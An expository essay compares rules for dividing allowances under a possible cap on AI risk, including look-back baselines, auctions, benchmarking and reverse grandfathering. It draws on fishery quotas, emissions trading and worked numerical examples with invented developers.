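In November 1993 the US government published rules dividing the catch of halibut and sablefish off Alaska into tradable quotas. A boat's owner or lessee qualified only if the boat had legally landed either fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990, and the size of the quota depended on the boat's landings between 1984 and 1990. Nash writes that those years ended before anyone announced an allocation. An owner who first heard about quotas in 1992 could not get a larger one by catching more fish.

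The regional council that designed the quotas chose these dates to prevent a race. It explained in 1992 that counting later years would have drawn in new boats and encouraged extreme fishing methods. Some owners who received no quota sued, arguing that the law required the council to consider present participation in the fishery. A federal appeals court upheld the cut-off in 1996, partly because a later one would have led people to invest in boats that were worth having only for the quota.

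American fishery councils often publish a "control date" when they begin to consider limits, to warn that fishing after that date may not count towards a future allocation. A council can issue this notice before deciding whether to have quotas at all, but the notice isn't binding, and the council may later choose a different date.

Any fixed qualifying period treats some people badly. One halibut boat fished from 1984 to 1987, worked elsewhere for three years and returned in 1991. It received nothing, while a boat that fished only in 1989 received a quota. The appeals court called the case troubling because "perfectly innocent people going about their legitimate business" had suffered.

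A look-back baseline also does not reward firms that had cut back before the baseline period ended. The American sulphur dioxide law of 1990 based each power station's allowances on its average yearly fuel use in 1985–1987. The government multiplied this average by the station's 1985 emission rate or by 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units (BTU, a measure of heat), whichever was lower. Suppose three stations each burned 50 trillion BTU of fuel a year. A station that emitted 3 pounds per million BTU would get 30,000 tons of allowances, the same as one that emitted 1.2 pounds. A station that had already reached 0.6 pounds would get only 15,000 tons.

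A firm that holds back after the cut-off date loses no allowances. If a government divided AI risk allowances according to computation used in 2025, pausing training in 2026 would not reduce any firm's share. A government could promise today, as with a control date, that no activity after a stated day will count towards any future allocation, even before it decides whether to cap AI risk.

But AI companies grow quickly, so the older the baseline, the more of them have good reason to complain about it. Suppose Alder used 300 units of training computation in 2025, Birch used 100, and Cedar, then a small start-up, used 5. Under the invented budget of 0.9 percentage points, a 2025 baseline would give Cedar 0.011 points, compared with 0.10 under the 2027–2028 baseline. Cedar would have to buy allowances or shrink, and would no doubt press the government for a later date, as several data-centre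 developers did in Texas.

### Will governments keep their promise?

A look-back baseline removes the reward for expanding if the government allocates shares only once. If the government later recalculates the shares, the baseline removes that reward only if companies also believe that their current activity will not count.

The European Commission tried to give companies that assurance when carbon trading began in 2005. *The Ten-Year Rule* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Commission wanted allowances for the second phase, 2008–2012, to depend on measures from before 2005. European rules also barred governments from redistributing allowances during a phase in response to what companies did in that phase.

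The assurance about the second phase was fairly weak. Åhman and colleagues' abstract presents it as a requirement, but the paper says only that the Commission had "reportedly signaled" a preference for the earlier base years. Neuhoff and colleagues doubted that such promises would last, and the US Congress had already updated a base for farm subsidies that had seemed fixed.

Keeping the promise for too long is also a problem, because the case for compensating past investment weakens as a power station wears out. Åhman and colleagues note that a 2005 American rule would keep awarding sulphur dioxide allowances for decades based on fuel burned in 1985–1987.

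Åhman and colleagues propose updating the baseline with a ten-year delay, so that companies would get allowances based on their activity ten years earlier. They expect this to have little or no effect on current decisions. They also suggest that moving gradually to auctions over ten years might be even better.

Delaying the allowances may do less than expected to weaken the incentive to expand. If a company discounts future money at 5 percent a year, an allowance due in ten years keeps 61 percent of its value. At 10 percent, it keeps 39 percent. Doubt about whether the rule will last weakens the incentive more. If the company discounting at 10 percent also sees a 10 percent chance each year that the government will scrap the rule, the allowance keeps only about 13 percent of its value.

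Ten years is also too long for AI. An allocation made in 2026 would depend on activity in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

### When updating does no harm

Updating does not always raise emissions once a cap is in force. *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Böhringer and Lange, 2005) identifies conditions under which it can be efficient. The market must be closed, with a fixed total and no outside trade, and later allowances must rise with past emissions at the same rate for every firm.

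To see why, suppose the permit price is €20 without updating. The government then announces that each ton emitted this year will earn half a permit next year, and firms value next year's money at 90 percent of today's. The future half permit is worth 45 percent of the permit price, so the net cost of emitting a ton falls to 55 percent of that price. Firms want to emit more, but the cap keeps total emissions from rising, so they bid up the permit price until the net cost is €20 again, at about €36. Every firm faces the same net cost as before, so the same firms make the same cuts.

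If the market is open and the price stays at €20 because outsiders set it, the net cost falls to €11 and firms emit more. The result also fails if some firms earn more per ton than others, because those that earn more face a lower net cost and make too few cuts.

A national cap on AI risk might meet these conditions if developers couldn't move abroad. But the conditions don't help before the cap takes effect, when nothing limits the total. They also depend on the regulator measuring each firm's activity accurately, and developers could inflate a count of training computation with useless runs.

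### Companies that learn to expect a look-back

Nash expects look-back baselines to become less effective with use. The first, and perhaps the second and third, may surprise everyone, but sophisticated companies will eventually learn to anticipate them and expand as soon as they suspect a rule is possible, well before any official proposal.

Nash proposes varying the criteria unpredictably within limits. One fishery might use the three years just before the programme, and another a five-year period that ended three years before it. He compares this to a teacher who won't say which topics will be on the exam. The criteria still have to reward something worthwhile, and he would not vary which groups are eligible, such as boat owners or crew.

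Making it unpredictable which year will count spreads the race over more years but may not reduce the total extra activity. In the earlier example, a firm made the most profit at 10 units and expected each extra unit to bring an allowance worth 2 today. Suppose now that only one year will count and that there is no discounting between years.

| Which year counts | Extra activity | Total extra activity | Current profit lost |
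|---|---|---|---|
| One known future year | 2 units in that year | 2 | 2 |
| One of the next ten years, chosen at random | 0.2 units in each of ten years | 2 | 0.2 |
| One of ten years chosen at random, seven of them already over | 0.2 units in each of three years | 0.6 | 0.06 |

If all ten candidate years lie ahead, the firm expands by the same total amount, so the environment does not benefit. The firm wastes much less money, though, because it stays close to its most profitable level. Total expansion is smaller only in the last row, where most of the candidate years are already over.

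Nash thinks that hedging is more expensive when the regulator counts three randomly drawn years out of ten than when it counts seven. The number matters to a firm that couldn't absorb the loss from an unlucky draw, but not to one that cares only about its average return. If the regulator averages more years, each is more likely to count but carries less weight, so the expected reward for expanding in any one year is unchanged. Nash also notes that wealthier companies can hedge by expanding in every candidate year, which would favour the largest AI developers.

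Once companies expect a look-back, they may also compete to influence which years are chosen. Nash warns that a legislature could adopt a formula that looks neutral but favours certain companies. This would be especially easy in AI, because the few developers could each work out which year suited them. He suggests that a body not beholden to any one group might resist such pressure, as fishery councils sometimes can. A public lottery over completed years would go further by preventing companies from lobbying for a particular result, though they could still lobby over which years went into the draw.

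### What records of past AI activity exist?

The leading AI companies have discussed limits so publicly that a look-back baseline might not surprise them. Another objection, from Costello and Grainger, is that a regulator cannot look back at activity nobody measured. Carbon dioxide emissions and fish catches often went unrecorded before regulation.

AI developers do leave records. Cloud providers log chip use, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to document the computation used to train most new general-purpose models. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

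These records were designed for purposes other than dividing a budget. Documentation about a finished model may leave out abandoned runs and experiments, which can use a great deal of computation. A developer with its own data centres gets no bill for chip time there, and its electricity bills show total power use but not the split between training and serving customers.

A regulator would therefore depend partly on figures that companies compiled after learning how they would be used. A company could reclassify old customer work as training. Requiring developers to preserve their logs now would make this harder. Nash notes that a government may want to collect more data than it needs so that nobody can tell which figures will matter, although this costs more.

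### Equal shares and auctions

A formula that doesn't depend on past activity avoids most of these problems. In A = F + θe, equal shares and full auctions both set θ to zero. A firm then gains no allowance by expanding, so it stays at its most profitable level, as it would if it expected no rule. In the earlier example, that level is 10 units rather than 12. The firm still has no reason to cut back to 7, the best level for society, until the cap takes effect.

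Equal shares still reward being counted as a developer. If each licensed company gets 0.30 points of risk, Alder could register two subsidiaries and claim 0.60. A regulator would have to treat companies under common ownership as one developer and set a minimum size. Any minimum would encourage companies just below it to grow, as the output thresholds in the European carbon market did.

An auction gives nobody a reason to split up or to build a record of activity. Costello and Grainger cite Cramton and Kerr (2002), who prefer auctions partly because they encourage innovation and spare politicians from deciding who gets what. They also cite Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), who argue that free allowances may be politically necessary. The early European market supports this point, since governments had to give away at least 95 percent of allowances in the first phase and 90 percent in the second.

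How much it takes to buy the industry's consent depends on how strict the cap is. Åhman and colleagues show that if a market cuts emissions by 5 percent and the cost of each further cut rises steadily, the remaining allowances are worth 38 times what the cuts cost. If emissions start at 100 tons and the permit price is P, the five tons of cuts cost an average of P/2 per ton, or 2.5P in all, while the remaining 95 allowances are worth 95P. A government could therefore auction most of the allowances and still compensate the industry.

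Under a strict cap on AI risk, by contrast, even giving away all the allowances might not fully compensate developers. Suppose developers currently impose 3 points of risk and the cap is 0.9, a cut of 70 percent. By the same arithmetic, the cuts cost 35P and the remaining allowances are worth only 30P. If the government auctioned the allowances, developers would pay for both the cuts and the allowances, so they would probably resist very strongly.

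Auctions also leave developers one reason to hurry, because a developer that expects to pay for permits later can save money by training its next model now. The developer is avoiding a cost rather than building up a baseline, but the extra danger is much the same. A government could reduce that danger by also requiring permits to run models trained before the rule takes effect.

### Benchmarking

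Under benchmarking, a firm gets more allowances if it produces more, but not if it pollutes more per unit of output. For AI, suppose each developer gets 0.01 points of risk for every billion dollars of revenue, so a developer with $20 billion gets 0.20 points. If it halves its risk through better safeguards, it keeps all 0.20 points and can sell the ones it no longer needs. Under a rule based on assessed risk, it would lose part of its allowance.

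The same developer has a reason to chase revenue before the cut-off date. Whether this adds danger depends on how it attracts customers. Cutting prices on an existing model might add little, but rushing out a more capable one could add a lot. The uniform benchmark that did little harm in Neuhoff and colleagues' simulations relied on a common unit of output, the megawatt-hour, which is equally useful whether it comes from coal or gas, but AI has no comparable unit. If the regulator counted computation as output, as Bornstein and Bedi propose, the benchmark would reward the activity that the cap was meant to limit.

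### Subtracting for past activity

Reverse grandfathering makes θ negative, so each unit of activity before the rule reduces a firm's allowance. Nash mentioned this possibility in a 2009 footnote, and Costello and Grainger later worked out how large the deduction should be.

Let τ* (tau star) be the permit price when the regulator has set the cap at the best level for society. A firm that had to pay this price would stop where its marginal profit equalled τ*. Before the market opens it instead stops where marginal profit equals −δωθ, the condition given earlier. To make the firm behave as if it were already paying the price, the regulator sets −δωθ equal to τ*, which gives

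θ = −τ*/(δω)

Dividing by δω makes up for the delay and for the chance that the market never opens. In the running example, the best level is 7 units and τ* is 3. If δω is 0.5, θ is −6. Each unit costs the firm 6 in future allowances, which it values at 3 today, so it cuts back from 10 units to 7 before any law requires it to.

Costello and Grainger assume that firms may refuse the free allocation. A firm that refuses can emit as much as it likes before the market opens without a deduction, but then has to buy every permit. The following invented example adds a more productive firm, whose profit is 20e − e²/2.

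| | Smaller firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Activity if it expects no rule | 10 | 20 |
| Best level for society | 7 | 17 |
| Deduction at that level | 42 | 102 |
| F needed for the firm to accept | More than 51 | More than 111 |

Each firm gives up 4.5 of current profit by cutting back. With δω at 0.5, this is worthwhile only if its allowance is worth more than 9 after the deduction. If the regulator sets F at 60 for both, the smaller firm accepts and cuts back to 7. The larger firm would end up below zero, so it refuses and stays at 20.

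Raising F to just over 111 would bring in both firms, but the regulator would then give away allowances worth about 78 under a cap whose permits are worth only 72 (the two firms use 24 units at a price of 3). The most productive firms refuse because the deduction grows with activity while F is the same for every firm.

The method also works badly when firms think the rule is unlikely. If δω were 0.05 instead of 0.5, θ would have to be −60. The smaller firm would then need an allowance worth more than 90 after the deduction, even though the 7 permits it would use are worth only 21. The regulator would have to know how likely firms think the rule is, and firms may disagree about that.

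### The simulated gain

Costello and Grainger tested reverse grandfathering in the high-seas fishing simulation where ordinary grandfathering had caused large losses. The best permit price was $594 a ton. With δ at 0.9 and ω at 1, as before, the formula gives θ = −$660 a ton.

When F was zero, all 4,898 vessels refused, so the result was the same as with no rule. When F was $450,000, about 60 percent accepted. The regulator could do better with a smaller deduction that more of the productive vessels would accept. Among rules whose allowances were worth no more in total than the capped catch rights, the best one had a θ of −$300 a ton and an F of $809,000.

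| | Fish stock (million tons) | Annual catch (million tons) | Annual profits ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 32 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Expected reverse grandfathering | 38 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Market opened at once | 51 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Reverse grandfathering raises profits, the simulation's measure of welfare, by about 14 percent compared with no regulation, based on the figures in the paper's table. The paper's text gives 16 percent, and rounding in the table could explain the difference. The rule achieves roughly two-fifths of the gain from opening the market immediately, an option Costello and Grainger regard as impractical.

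Costello and Grainger calculate that the owners of 81 percent of vessels would prefer this arrangement, including the later market, to never being regulated. The other 19 percent of vessels are the most productive. Their owners benefit from the larger fish stock while others hold back, but they lose overall because they later have to buy their fishing rights. Costello and Grainger acknowledge that these owners might have enough political influence to block the market.

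The simulation includes only the 4,898 vessels observed in 2018, so it does not test whether such a large F would draw in others. Promising rights worth up to $809,000 to each vessel that catches very little would attract many new boats. Each might do little harm, as Costello and Grainger argue of unproductive entrants generally, but each would claim a share of the same capped total. A regulator would need a control date for eligibility to keep them out.

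### If frontier developers refuse

A few refusals would matter more in AI than in fishing. In the invented example, Alder uses two-thirds of the three developers' training computation. If Birch and Cedar cut back and Alder refuses, most of the activity continues, at the developer most likely to reach a dangerous capability first. Alder might also move further ahead of its rivals, which could discourage them from holding back.

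But refusing is attractive only if a company can buy permits later. With just three developers, Alder might have to buy them from Birch and Cedar, which could refuse to sell or charge a very high price. If permits could not be traded, refusing would mean giving up frontier AI once the cap took effect. Alder would then probably accept if it believed the government would shut down the country's leading developer, but it might well doubt that.

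A government could instead make the deduction compulsory and bill Alder if its allowance fell below zero. This would effectively tax activity that was legal at the time, and Alder would surely challenge it in court.

A more promising solution is to give larger firms a larger F, based only on their activity before a control date. Costello and Grainger suggest that a formula with different rates at different levels of activity might keep productive firms participating, and this would be another way to do that. In the two-firm example, the regulator could set F at 60 for the smaller firm and 120 for the larger one. Each would accept an allowance worth 18 after the deduction, for a total of 36 out of 72. Neither could raise its F by expanding now, because only activity before the control date would count. However, companies that held back before that date would get less, and the regulator would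 again need reliable old records.

Reverse grandfathering also gives developers a reason to hide chips or rent them abroad, because chips that inspectors don't know about avoid a deduction. The regulator would have to detect this before it had the powers that usually come with a cap.

### The investment case for grandfathering

Rules that remove the reward for expanding may also remove a reward for useful investment. Anderson, Arnason and Libecap made this argument for grandfathering in fisheries in a 2011 paper. According to Costello and Grainger's summary, the three argue that auctions discourage research and development when firms have trouble raising capital.

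For example, suppose a fishing company has $10 million and cannot borrow. If it must spend $6 million on quotas at auction, it has $4 million left to research better ways of finding fish. If the quotas are free, it could spend the full $10 million on that research. A company that can borrow easily would fund any profitable research under either system.

This explains why free allowances can help, but not why they should depend on past activity. A fixed grant of $6 million in quotas would leave the company with just as much money. Grandfathering encourages more investment than a fixed grant only if companies expect it, because the promise of a larger allowance gives them more reason to build up the business. That expectation also causes the race, so a regulator can hardly prevent the race by making the baseline a complete surprise and still keep the encouragement to invest.

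The argument is also weaker when the investment itself creates the danger. Finding a new fishing ground may benefit everyone if a catch limit protects the stock, but research that makes AI more capable may be what a risk cap is meant to slow.

Investment in safety is a better candidate for protection. Nash cites Steven Shavell's argument that companies may invest too little in long-lasting precautions if a later rule could make them obsolete. A developer deciding whether to build an expensive secure data centre might want assurance that it could keep using it under stricter standards. A government could give that assurance without increasing the developer's risk allowance, which would protect the precaution without rewarding expansion.

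### The rules compared

The following table applies the rules to AI developers who hear about a risk cap before it takes effect.

| Rule | Incentive to expand beforehand | Treatment of early restraint | Data needed | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering with a future baseline | Strong | Penalised | Activity during the baseline period | Newcomers and developers that paused |
| Look-back baseline | None if developers did not foresee it and do not expect updating | Penalised before the cut-off, protected after it | Reliable old records | Developers that have grown since |
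| Unpredictable baseline years | Weaker only if some candidate years are over | Depends on the years chosen | Records for every candidate year | Developers that cannot afford to hedge |
| Updating after ten years | Weak to moderate | Penalised ten years later | Continuous records | Newcomers |
| Equal shares | None, but a reason to enter or split up | Neither rewarded nor penalised | A list of developers and their owners | The largest developers |
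| Auction | None, but a reason to train before permits are required | Neither rewarded nor penalised | No past records | Most existing developers |
| Benchmarking | A reason to raise output | Safer methods protected, lower output penalised | Output and a standard rate of risk | Developers with high risk for their output |
| Reverse grandfathering | Reversed for those that accept, unchanged for those that refuse | Rewarded | Activity that developers have a reason to hide | The largest developers |
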